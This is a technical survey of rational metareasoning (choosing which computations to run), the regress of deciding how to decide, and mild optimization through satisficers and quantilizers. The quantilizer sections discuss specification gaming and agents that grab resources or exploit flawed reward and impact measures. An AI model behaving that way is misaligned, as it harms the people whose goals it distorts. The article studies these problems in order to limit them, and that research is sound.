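# Choosing what to think about: rational metareasoning, its infinite regress, and mild optimization

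## What it means to choose one's own computations, and what makes optimization mild

Rational metareasoning is the study of how an agent with limited time and computing power should decide what to think about. Under the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should take the best available action. But finding that action takes computation, which takes time, and an action that comes too late may be worth nothing. So the agent also has to choose which computations to run, and making that choice takes computation too. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have worked on versions of this problem since the 1950s.

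Mild optimization is a newer topic than metareasoning and comes from AI safety. It means pursuing a goal well enough without trying to get every further gain. The worry is that optimizing very hard tends to exploit small errors in how the goal is stated. Both topics apply to any agent that should act mildly and also has to decide what to think about and for how long.

### One chess program, two choices

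A chess program with ninety seconds for its next move has to choose which lines of play to examine before it chooses a move. It can follow a queen sacrifice six moves deeper, check whether a quiet rook move loses a pawn, or stop and play whatever looks best so far. The object level consists of reasoning and choices about the move itself, and the metalevel consists of reasoning and choices about which lines to examine and when to stop. Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning in order to control it.

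The boundary between object-level and metalevel work is easy to misplace. Examining the queen sacrifice is object-level work because it bears on what to play, while deciding to examine it before the rook move is metalevel work. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe this arrangement as two machines. The object-level machine carries out the computations. It expands a position into the positions that can follow, scores those at the edge of the search and passes the scores back to the current position. The metalevel machine controls which computation comes next.

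Many programs make few metalevel choices while they run. A program that always searches to the same depth makes almost none, because its programmer made them beforehand. Iterative deepening adds one choice, which is when to stop. The program searches one move ahead, then two, then three, so it has a move ready whenever it stops.

*Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) applies the same division outside games, to software that picks a learning algorithm for a given data set. The object level is fitting one model to the data, and the metalevel is deciding which algorithms and settings to try. One tool, auto-sklearn, first tries the configurations that did well on earlier data sets. Another, ML-Plan, determines when to stop exploring new candidates and spend the remaining time re-examining the best ones.

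### Choosing well when choosing has a price

The standard theory is expected utility maximization. Utility is a number U(s) for how good an outcome s is. To score an action a, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · U(s), summed over all outcomes s

It then takes the action with the highest score. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, a chess move with a 50% chance of winning and a 20% chance of losing scores 0.3.

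Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that this demands too much. The agent needs a definite value and a probability for every possible outcome, and Simon saw no evidence that people make these calculations, or could, when a decision is at all complex. The alternative he proposed is now called satisficing. A satisficer sets an aspiration level, accepts any option whose value meets it, and then stops searching.

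Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000 even if both are satisfactory. One of Simon's replies is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller never gets to choose between the two prices. Simon's 1953 draft, under the same title, adds that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. The searcher can also respond to a failed search by considering a wider set of options.

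This can save a lot of thinking. Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking only for continuations that led to clearly won positions, he cut the number worth examining to fewer than 100.

This saving occurs at the metalevel, because a player who wants a winning move and has no preference among winning moves can skip most lines as irrelevant to the decision. The player can stop searching once every possible outcome of some move is satisfactory, since further information cannot improve the choice. Simon points out that the searcher never has to estimate how much effort it would have taken to get that information. But the argument holds only if the searcher is certain that all the outcomes are satisfactory.

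The statistician I. J. Good took a different route and put the price of thinking into the sum. In 1971 he defined "type II" rationality, which Russell and Subramanian quote as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs." Written out, the agent should pick the sequence of computations c that maximizes

EU(a_c) − cost(c)

where a_c is the action in which the sequence ends. A satisficer stops when it reaches a preset level. A type II agent stops when more thinking would cost more than it brings in.

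Type II rationality is an awkward standard for single decisions. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, if a chess program has a fixed time limit for each move, the ideal type II agent runs the sequence of node expansions that leads to the best move within that limit. An unlimited reasoner would usually choose the same move, but the match is partly accidental, since the program might have abandoned the move given more time. Finding that sequence may also take far more computation than the chess itself. Good proposed a fairly simple metalevel procedure for chess, which falls well short of optimal. Russell and Subramanian find it hard to see how a type II agent could justify such a shortcut when the optimization covers only one decision. A shortcut can be justified by its results over many decisions, so they judge programs instead of single deliberations.

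### Four notions of rationality

Russell and Subramanian set out four properties that a designer might aim for.

- A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant so as to maximize its expected utility, given what it has learned so far. Because choosing takes time, no such agent exists outside trivial environments.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to deliberate. A chess program can have this property and still take 10^50 times too long to move.
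- A metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of computations and resulting action for each decision, which is how Russell and Subramanian read Good's type II rationality. The metalevel problem takes time of its own and is often harder than the object-level problem.
- A bounded optimal agent runs a program that does as well as any program its machine can run in its environment.

Only the last of these is a standard that some program is sure to meet, at least when the machine can run finitely many programs, because one of them must do at least as well as the rest. The notation of Hüllermeier and colleagues makes the change visible. Let V be the expected score, on a performance measure U, of an agent in an environment E. Perfect rationality asks for the best rule f from perceptions to actions:

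f_opt = argmax V(f, E, U), over all rules f

Bounded optimality asks for the best program P on a given machine M, where f(P, M) is the rule that results from running P on M:

P_opt = argmax V(f(P, M), E, U), over all programs P that M can run

The second formula has no separate penalty for thinking, because a program that thinks too long acts too late and so gets a lower score V. This is also why bounded optimality can serve as an answer to the regress problem, in which choosing a decision procedure well seems to require another procedure to choose it, and so on without end.

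All four notions take the utility function as given and correct. An agent that does better by any of these standards gets more of whatever its utility function rewards, including anything the designer included by mistake.

### Painting one car pink

The stock example of mild optimization comes from GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization* (2025), a reference page on a site that mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong. Someone asks a powerful AI system to paint one car pink. If the system is a mild optimizer, it does so and stops, without filling galaxies with pink cars or working on the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

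Capping the utility function, a natural first attempt, does not make an agent mild. Suppose the agent gets utility 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, so the agent doesn't want more cars for their own sake. But it still maximizes expected utility, which here is the probability that at least one car is pink, so it prefers a plan with probability 0.9999 to one with probability 0.999. It therefore has reason to add a second coat of paint, then a guard for the car, then a few spare pink cars in case something happens to the first. According to GreaterWrong, the agent will use up all the energy it can reach if for every prospect there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg of energy.

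Simon's two-valued pay-off was a cap of this kind. It ended his chess player's search because the player had found a move that was certain to win, so nothing remained to gain. A car painter in an uncertain world never has a plan that is certain to produce a pink car, so with the same pay-off function it can always gain something by acting or thinking further.

Another possible repair is to penalize side effects. GreaterWrong treats low impact as a useful addition to mildness, not a substitute for it. An agent that maximizes a score with an impact penalty will push the measured impact as close to zero as it can, and in doing so it can exploit any subtle flaw in the measure.

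A better attempt sets the aspiration level on expected utility itself, so the agent may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Simon's 1953 draft listed a rule of this form among its variants. The agent can now paint the car and stop, but the rule doesn't limit how hard it optimizes. It also permits a plan that succeeds with probability 0.99999999, and may well permit the agent to replace itself with a maximizer. The agent may optimize more than it needs to even without replacing itself. According to GreaterWrong, at many steps in an agent's cognition, taking the highest-ranking candidate is as easy as taking a random high-ranking one.

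### The quantilizer

In *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that directly limits how hard an agent optimizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the paper. The rule needs a base distribution over actions that the designer trusts to be reasonably safe on average, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human would be to perform it. A quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of this distribution.

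In the car example, the base distribution might describe how people in paint shops do the job. A 0.01-quantilizer ranks those ways by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they add up to 1% of the base probability, and draws one of them in proportion to its base probability. A bizarre plan that lands in the top 1% therefore stays as rare relative to the other plans there as it was among people.

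The guarantee takes only a few lines. Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An action wholly inside the top fraction gets Q(a) = γ(a)/q, since dividing by q makes the probabilities in that fraction add up to one. An action below the cut gets zero. One action may straddle the cut, and it receives whatever probability is left over. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that this leftover is also at most γ(a)/q: the actions down to and including the straddling one hold at least q of the base probability, so giving each of them its full γ(a)/q would already use up everything there is to hand out. So for every action

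Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) keeps the inequality pointing the same way, and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a) = (1/q) · E_γ[c]

The expected cost under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. This bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designer doesn't have to specify one. The bound is useful against a faulty utility function because it covers even harms the designer never thought of.

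When q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. Suppose one plan in the base distribution does $1,000,000 of damage, people choose it one time in a million, and all other plans are harmless. The base expected cost is $1, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most $100, and the quantilizer picks the disastrous plan at most one time in 10,000. A maximizer whose utility estimate ranks that plan first picks it every time, at a cost of $1,000,000. But if people chose the plan one time in a hundred, the bound on the quantilizer's probability of picking it would be 100 × 0.01 = 1, which rules out nothing. The designer therefore has to keep q far above the base probability of the disasters they fear.

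One measure of optimization strength is the density ratio, the largest factor by which a choice procedure raises any action's probability above its probability under the base distribution. Sampling directly from the base distribution has a ratio of 1, and a q-quantilizer has a ratio of at most 1/q. A maximizer that settles on an action with a base probability of one in a billion has a ratio of a billion. A satisficer that settles on the same action because it happened to meet the aspiration level has the same ratio, so setting an aspiration level does not limit the ratio.

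For a given ceiling, the quantilizer also gets the most utility. This result is Taylor's, and Carey's post *When to Use Quantilization* (2019) restates it in terms of this ratio. If no action may receive more than t times its base probability, the best plan is a quantilizer with q = 1/t, which gives the top-ranked actions exactly t times their base probability until the total reaches 1. The designer then chooses a single number to trade estimated utility against guaranteed safety.

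### Where the guarantee gives out

The bound is relative to the base distribution, and a bad base distribution gives a bad bound. Carey works out when that happens. He splits true performance into the explicit reward U that the designer wrote down and an implicit reward I that the designer left out, and supposes that human demonstrations score at least −k on the implicit part on average. If the implicit reward is never positive, so that the written reward only ever overstates how well things went, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

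E_Q[U] − k/q

which is the same 1/q bound with the missing reward counted as a cost. If the implicit reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, the guarantee disappears. Ordinary actions may then do great hidden harm and great hidden good that cancel out on average, and a quantilizer can keep the harm while losing the good. MIRI reports a related weakness from Taylor's paper: quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Where the written reward only understates performance, within some limit, Carey finds that either plain optimization or plain imitation has the better guarantee.

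Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose written reward was deliberately wrong. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, while the true aim was to keep moving. In all three tasks, the reinforcement learning agents scored high on the written reward but had low true performance, and the quantilizers beat them. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, a car in a valley and a pinball game. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. The quantilizers learned from a finite set of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal rule, so a designer should not expect the bound to hold exactly in a trained system.

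A separate problem is that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, as MIRI's summary notes. Some arithmetic shows one way repetition weakens the bound. If the base distribution treats successive choices as independent and a 0.01-quantilizer is applied to each separately, any single choice becomes at most 100 times as likely as under the base distribution. But a particular pair of choices can become 10,000 times as likely, and a particular run of five can become 10^10 times as likely. This matters for deliberation, which is a long run of small choices, because the bound of 100 on each step gives little protection if the harm lies in the combination.

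The definition of the quantilizer also takes the ranking of actions as given. A working agent has to compute that ranking, and with limited time it must decide which plans to evaluate, how closely to look at each, and when to stop. Suppose it makes these decisions by always running the computation with the highest expected return. Maximizing over thoughts in this way might undo the mildness in action, in which case the designer will want the choice of thoughts to be mild as well. But a quantilizer over thoughts would need its own ranking of thoughts, and working out that ranking takes more thought. Can the choice of thoughts be mild without an endless series of levels?

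## Working out whether a computation is worth its cost

Rational metareasoning applies decision theory's method for valuing information to computations. An agent compares how good its decision would be now with how good it expects the decision to be after the computation, and the difference is the most it should give up to do the computation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces this idea to Matheson, who took it from information value theory in 1968, and to Good, who independently proposed it for chess the same year.

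Suppose an agent has two possible actions. Action A is certainly worth 0.5. Action B is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 0.4. An agent that acts at once takes A and gets 0.5. Now give the agent a computation that reveals what B is worth. Four times in ten it finds that B is worth 1 and switches to B. The other six times it keeps A. Its expected value is then

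0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.7

The computation raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.7, so it is worth running at any cost below 0.2.

The computation helps only when it changes the agent's choice. If A were worth 1, the computation would be worth nothing, however much the agent learned about B. A less reliable computation is worth less. If it gives the right answer about B only 80% of the time, the agent switches in 44% of cases, sometimes wrongly. The agent's expected value then rises only to 0.6, so the computation is worth 0.1.

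A computation can have drawbacks besides its running time. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz divided the value of a computation into an object-related part and an inference-related part. When a doctor consults a diagnostic program, the object-related part is the value of the treatment the doctor ends up choosing. The inference-related part covers the delay while the program runs and the doctor's difficulty in following its reasoning. The net value of more computation is the gain in the object-related part minus the loss in the inference-related part. A rough method that answers quickly can therefore be worth more than an exact one that answers late, depending on how urgent the case is.

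### The metalevel decision problem

An agent usually has many computations available and can run them one after another, with each result affecting which one is worth running next. Hay and colleagues therefore treat the choice of computations as a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of sequential choice, in which an agent moves from state to state by its actions and collects rewards or pays costs on the way. The metalevel version has five parts:

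- A belief state b records what the agent currently believes about the value of each action, given the results of its computations so far.
- In each belief state the agent can run one of several computations c, or stop.
- A computation moves the agent from belief b to a new belief b′ with probability P(b′ | b, c). The agent can't foresee the result, but it knows how likely each result is.
- Each computation has a cost, which Hay and colleagues take to be the same every time.
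- When the agent stops, it takes the action that looks best and receives that action's expected utility. Write this stopping value as S(b).

Let V(b) be the value of being in belief state b and choosing well from there on. The agent can stop or compute, so

V(b) = the larger of S(b) and max Q(b, c) over all computations c

where Q(b, c) = −cost(c) + Σ P(b′ | b, c) · V(b′), summed over all new beliefs b′

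The value of computation is what the agent gains by running c, and then continuing as well as it can, compared with stopping at once:

VOC(c, b) = Q(b, c) − S(b)

This definition goes back to Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). A computation's value is how much it improves the eventual decision, minus its own cost and the cost of any computations that follow. The optimal rule is to run the computation with the highest value and stop when no computation has a positive value. In the example with A and B, the computation's value is 0.2 minus its cost.

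In a game program the improvement takes a simple form. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper from 1990 that went online much later, considers a computation about a move other than the current favourite. Let α be the value of the current favourite, and p(x) the probability density of the other move's value after the computation. The expected benefit is

∫ p(x) · (x − α) dx, taken from α upwards

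Results below α add nothing to the computation's value, because they leave the choice unchanged. In the example, only one result exceeds α = 0.5, and it contributes 0.4 · (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, as before. A computation about the current favourite is instead useful when the favourite turns out to be worse than the runner-up.

The model assumes that computations "have no external effects" (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017, *Learning to select computations*). They change what the agent believes and use up time or other resources, but they don't change anything in the world outside the agent. This assumption is important for a safety argument because it means that, apart from delay and resource use, an agent's thinking can do harm only through the action it finally takes. Two agents that take the same action after the same delay have the same effect on the world, whatever each of them thought about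 first. An agent that runs its computations by sending queries to other people's servers doesn't satisfy the assumption.

### Looking one step ahead

The definition of VOC refers to everything the agent might compute later, so working it out takes a lot of computation. The usual shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call this the single-step assumption, and Hay and colleagues call the resulting rule the myopic policy. The rule replaces V(b′) with S(b′) in the formula for Q, so the agent only has to consider what it would do right after this computation.

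A small example shows how this goes wrong. Action A is worth 0.6. Action B pays 1 if two hidden fair bits match and nothing if they differ, so its expected value is 0.5. The agent can look at either bit for a small fee. After seeing one bit it still has an even chance of a match, so B is still worth 0.5 and the agent still prefers A. Looking at either bit alone is therefore worth nothing, and a myopic agent stops and takes A. But an agent that looks at both bits finds a match half the time and takes B, and otherwise falls back on A:

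0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8

Looking at both bits is worth 0.2 before fees, so it is worthwhile whenever the fee per bit is below 0.1. The true value of computation for the first bit is 0.2 minus two fees, while its myopic value is minus one fee.

Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general. Their Othello program used it anyway and soundly beat an alpha-beta search, the standard method of the time, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs scored positions in the same way, but theirs examined far fewer. Russell's later version decided separately whether to generate each continuation of a position, instead of generating them all at once. It won six games and lost two against an alpha-beta search six moves deep. Eight games is a small sample, but the program examined only about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million,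 or about one for every sixty. The single-step assumption can therefore work well where single computations often change the choice, even though it fails badly on a constructed example.

### What an optimal chooser of computations does

Hay and colleagues prove several results about the optimal policy itself. Some concern how long it deliberates. Let d be the fixed cost of each computation, and let the value of perfect information be what the agent would gain by learning the true value of every action for free. Then the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most

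(value of perfect information) / d

The agent could always stop at once, so optimal deliberation is at least as good as stopping. Deliberation also can't improve the decision by more than perfect information would. The expected total fee for computation therefore can't exceed the value of perfect information. In the two-bit example, perfect information is worth 0.2, so with a fee of 0.01 per computation the bound is 20 computations, although the agent needs only two.

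The bound holds on average but not in every run. In a counterexample from Hay and colleagues, one action succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulation of the uncertain action doubles or halves the odds that it is the better one. If each simulation takes little enough time or money, the agent should continue as long as successes and failures differ by at most one. From a tie, there is always some chance that two more simulations produce another tie. Longer runs of ties are less likely, so the agent eventually stops with probability one, but no fixed number of computations is always enough. An unlucky optimal agent can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision was worth. A designer who wants a hard limit has to add one, for example by including the time or money already spent in the belief state.

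For some problems a fixed limit does exist, and the myopic policy helps to find it. If the myopic policy would compute, the optimal policy computes too, since running that single computation and stopping is already better than stopping now. The converse fails, as the two bits showed. But if the myopic policy would stop in a belief state and in every state that the agent could reach from it, then the optimal policy stops as well. Hay and colleagues apply this to a choice between a fallback of known value λ and one uncertain action, whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. After n simulations, the benefit of one more is at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3), which only shrinks as n grows. So the optimal policy runs at most

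λ(1 − λ)/d − 3 ≤ 1/(4d) − 3

simulations. When a simulation costs 0.01, that is 22.

Hay and colleagues show that an agent can't always choose the best computation by scoring each action only on what it knows about that action and then examining the one with the highest score. In their counterexample, action 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and action 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal chances. The agent also has a fallback of known value, and learning either action's exact value lowers its utility by 0.2. With a fallback of 0, examining action 1 first and then continuing optimally gains 0.05 over stopping, while examining action 2 first gains 0.0125. With a fallback of 1, examining action 1 first gains 0.1375 and examining action 2 first gains 0.2. The agent's beliefs about the two actions are the same in both cases, but the better one to examine changes with the fallback, so a rule that scores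 each action separately can't choose correctly in both.

Hay and colleagues also propose the blinkered policy, a compromise between the myopic and optimal policies. For each action, the agent works out the best sequence of computations about that action alone, however long, while holding its estimates of the other actions fixed. This solves the two-bit example, because both bits concern B. The policy requires each computation to inform the agent about only one action. In simulated choices among 25 actions, the blinkered policy clearly beat the others that Hay and colleagues tried. The myopic policy stopped improving as the cost of computation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single computation could change the choice.

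### Why simulations are not slot machines

Programs for the board game Go popularized a different approach. They choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many random continuations and records the results. Many of them used a rule from bandit problems to decide which continuation to try next. In a bandit problem, a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far.

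Hay and colleagues argue that the bandit problem is the wrong model for choosing which moves to simulate. A gambler pays real money for every pull of a bad machine, but a program that simulates a bad move loses only the time the simulation takes, which is normally the same as for a good move. A bandit rule therefore simulates poor-looking moves too rarely, even when a closer look at one could change the decision. Bandit rules also have no stopping condition, because the gambler is supposed to keep playing, whereas a program has to stop simulating and move.

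To test the alternative, they modified a strong Go program, Pachi, to choose simulations at the current position by their estimated value of information. Deeper in the tree it still used UCT, the usual bandit-based method, because they had no better proposal there. The program stopped when no simulation seemed worth the computation, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a 9 × 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against the unmodified UCT version. The advantage was largest with a moderate number of simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves when there were very few, while the saved simulations were worth little when there were very many.

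### How hard the choice of computations is

Shortcuts of this kind are common because the exact problem is often intractable. Conitzer and Sandholm proved this in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003) for three tasks that most metareasoning systems face in some form. They described the tasks using standard classes of difficulty. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and NP-complete if its own solutions are also quick to check. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of such a problem. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and are probably harder still.

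**Dividing time among several problems.** In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve its trucks' delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much money each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, the company does best to split them between two cities, saving 2.5. With six, it should spend them all on the third city, saving 4. Finding the best division is NP-complete even without uncertainty. The problem is hard because some computations yield nothing at first and then a lot. It becomes easy if every extra hour yields less than the one before.

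**Dividing effort among possible actions.** A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all, but it has time to test only some of the sites before choosing. With the paper's numbers and five units of time, it should test for silver first, then for gold if it finds silver and for copper if it doesn't. Just deciding what to test first is NP-hard in general, even when each action allows at most one test with two possible results and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.

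**Choosing checks to identify a situation.** A robot has come to a gap in the floor that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Unless it knows for certain which one it faces, it should walk away. It can check whether it is inside a building, drop something and listen, or see whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for one check, it should find out whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping something, even though that check, like either of the two bits, could never give it the answer alone. Finding the best plan is NP-hard when each check has only one possible result in each situation, and PSPACE-hard when the results can vary by chance.

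These results describe the worst case. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that the policies decision theory recommends are not always feasible, but they don't regard the results as an argument against metareasoning. They suggest looking for special cases with fast solutions and for approximations that are always fast. The proofs also assume a fixed limit on deliberation. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how hard the problems become when the agent can compute for as long as it likes but computation lowers its utility.

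### Learning which computations to run

Callaway and colleagues avoid solving the metalevel problem afresh for every decision by training an agent to estimate the value of computation. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS), relies on an upper and a lower limit. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, then the improvement from a computation and whatever follows it is at least the myopic value of information and at most the value of perfect information. BMPS takes a point between the two:

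estimated VOC = w₁ · (myopic value) + w₂ · (value of perfect information) + w₃ · (value of perfect information about what c concerns) − w₄ · cost(c)

The third term is included because the value of perfect information about everything can be a very loose upper limit on the value of c when c concerns only a few facts. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to one, and the weight on cost is at least one to allow for later computations, so there are three numbers to learn. Bayesian optimization, a search procedure, tries different weights in simulation and keeps those that yield the highest reward after costs.

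The two-bit example shows why the mixture helps. The myopic value of the first bit is 0, and perfect information is worth 0.2. With half the weight on each, the agent values looking at the first bit at 0.1, so it looks if the penalty for looking is less than that. It stops once it has seen both bits, because there is nothing left to learn.

Callaway and colleagues tested BMPS on three kinds of artificial problem. In the simplest, the agent predicts one of two outcomes and only has to decide when to stop gathering evidence. BMPS came within 5.2% of the optimal policy at every cost of computation, and it beat the myopic policy by 20% on average when the optimal policy gathered more than one piece of evidence. In the second, the agent chooses among two to five actions with unknown success rates and can simulate any of them. In the hardest, the agent plans a path through a branching tree, and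 each computation reveals the reward at one point. The scores below are average rewards minus the cost of computation, given per step for the planning problem.

| Way of choosing computations | Choosing among actions | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | too slow to compute for large trees |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered policy (adapted for planning) | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic policy | 0.60 | 0.307 |
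| Deep Q-network, a general-purpose learning method | 0.58 | – |
| Computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

BMPS reached 98.4% of the optimal policy's score on the smaller trees, where that policy could be computed. The bottom row shows how much an agent can lose if it never considers whether to stop computing. BMPS and the blinkered policy score almost the same when choosing among actions, where each simulation concerns a single action. BMPS scores higher in planning, where one reward can affect the value of many paths.

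A further test counted the time the agent spent choosing computations, which the scores above leave out. An emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for a needless evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a badly hit city. Each simulation of the storm's effect on one city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. BMPS needed a few thousandths of a second to choose each simulation, but Callaway and colleagues counted this as 3.6 seconds to be cautious. BMPS still made better decisions than a manager who spread the simulations evenly over the cities. The result is weak evidence about cases where choosing a computation takes as long as running it. The test also left out training time, which is reasonable only if the agent will face many similar decisions.

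BMPS has two limitations that matter for larger agents. The time needed to calculate the exact value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities in the agent's model. The method also assumes the agent has an exact model of its own computations, including the probability of each result.

### Planning while still learning about the world

More recent theory extends the metalevel problem to agents that must learn about their environment by acting in it. *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* (Godara and Alemán, 2024) studies an agent that plays real slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the bandit model fits the actions, because every pull pays real money. Before each pull, the agent can think ahead by building a tree of possible futures, one branch at a time and at a fixed cost per branch. The metalevel problem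 is to decide which branches to add and when to pull. The number of partial trees grows too fast for this problem to be solved directly.

Two theorems make approximate solutions easier to find. The first is that an optimal agent never thinks for a while and then makes the pull it would have made anyway. The second is that adding branches never lowers the agent's own estimate of what a pull is worth. Together they let the agent discard many lines of thought without following them to the end.

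The claim about changing one's mind doesn't cover the opening example, where the agent is right to reveal B even though doing so leaves its choice unchanged 60% of the time. Revealing B has an uncertain result, while adding a given branch to the tree always produces the same larger tree, so an optimal policy can already take account of whether the larger tree would change the choice. A real agent would have to work that out. Godara and Alemán note that researchers on metareasoning usually describe the best policy and neglect the procedure that finds it, which could be evolution, development or the agent's own reasoning at the time. If the agent has to find the policy by its own reasoning, that search also takes computation.

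## Arguments about the infinite regress of deciding how to decide

The regress of decisions about how to decide starts from the cost of thinking. In 1967 the statistician L. J. Savage illustrated that cost with a bet on a remote digit of π, in a passage that Lipman (1991) quotes at the start of *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. Expected utility theory requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the theory requires the bettor to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow "for the cost of thinking" or whether that would "entail paradox".

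Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10 and all ten digits seem equally likely. A guess is then worth $1 and knowing the digit is worth $10, so the bettor should compute it only if that costs less than $9. This ordinary value-of-computation calculation seems to answer Savage, but it requires the bettor to know what the computation costs. For a remote digit, estimating the running time takes work too, and the bettor has to decide whether that work is worth doing.

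### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put the regress into two lines of algebra. A perfectly rational agent looks for the policy p with the highest utility:

max U(p), over all policies p

This is usually too hard, so the agent takes the cost of evaluating each policy into account and solves a different problem:

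max [U(p) − C(p)], over all policies p

If U′(p) stands for U(p) − C(p), the second problem is to maximize U′(p), which has the same form as the first. Evaluating U′ has its own cost, C′, which the second problem leaves out. An agent that wants to include it has to maximize U′ − C′, but this leaves out the cost of evaluating U′ − C′, and so on. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem at each level is typically harder than the one below it, which fits the hardness results for metalevel problems.

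They conclude that no agent can take full account of its own resources for deliberation. They accept metareasoning as a practical technique but deny that it solves the formal problem of bounded rationality. The algebra doesn't quite support so strong a conclusion. If the cost C′ is the same for every policy, subtracting it doesn't change their ranking, so the agent can ignore it. The regress arises only if the cost of thinking at each level depends on what the agent is evaluating at that level, which is why some working designs give the top level a fixed cost.

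Ortega and colleagues propose that the agent should try to maximize U without weighing the resources its thinking uses. It runs out of resources at a moment it can't foresee, and then has to act on whatever policy it has reached. To an observer, it looks as if it had maximized U − C for some cost function C. Formally, the agent works through a series of problems U − C₁, U − C₂, U − C₃ and so on, and doesn't know which cost function is the real one until it is interrupted. A chess program with iterative deepening behaves much like this.

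This removes the regress from the agent's own reasoning. But the proposal doesn't specify the order in which the agent works through the series, though Ortega and colleagues suggest going from lower costs to higher ones. Someone still has to choose a search that reaches decent policies early, because an agent with a bad search may have nothing useful when it is interrupted.

### Three different complaints

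*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes the regress as a growing series of decision problems. For example, someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year first faces D₀, in which the options are sums of money. But the person can also deliberate before choosing a sum, so D₁ adds the available ways of deliberating. D₂ adds ways of choosing how to deliberate, D₃ adds ways of making that choice, and each later problem improves on the one before it in the same way.

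The series gives rise to three complaints:

- **No complete description.** Every description of the person's problem seems to leave out some options.
- **No rational choice.** Even if a complete description exists, there may be nothing in it that it would be rational to do.
- **Poor fit.** People with limited time don't usually work from a rich account of their own higher-order thinking, so the longer descriptions look less and less like a problem that such people face.

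An answer to one complaint about the regress may not answer the others. Philosophers also disagree about what the problem is, and Thorstad refers readers to Hanti Lin (2014) and Smith (1991) for that discussion. Smith's title, *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?*, raises the more basic doubt of whether the problem exists. People do stop after a level or two, so one can also ask what makes it rational for them to stop there. Designers face this question directly because they have to build an agent that stops somewhere.

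### Lipman's construction

Lipman disputes the complaint that no complete description exists. He imagines an agent that can take $100 or f(1) dollars, where f(1) is 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 otherwise. The agent has the definition of f, so in one sense it knows the function, but it doesn't know which value of f(1) the definition implies.

Lipman treats this ignorance as ordinary uncertainty. The agent gives some probability to logically impossible states of the world, such as one in which a prime number is composite. When it computes, it recognizes that some of these states are inconsistent and discards them. This lets the agent value learning a logical fact in the same way as learning an empirical one. Lipman traces the approach to Ian Hacking's reply to Savage, also from 1967.

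The description of the agent's problem then grows in steps:

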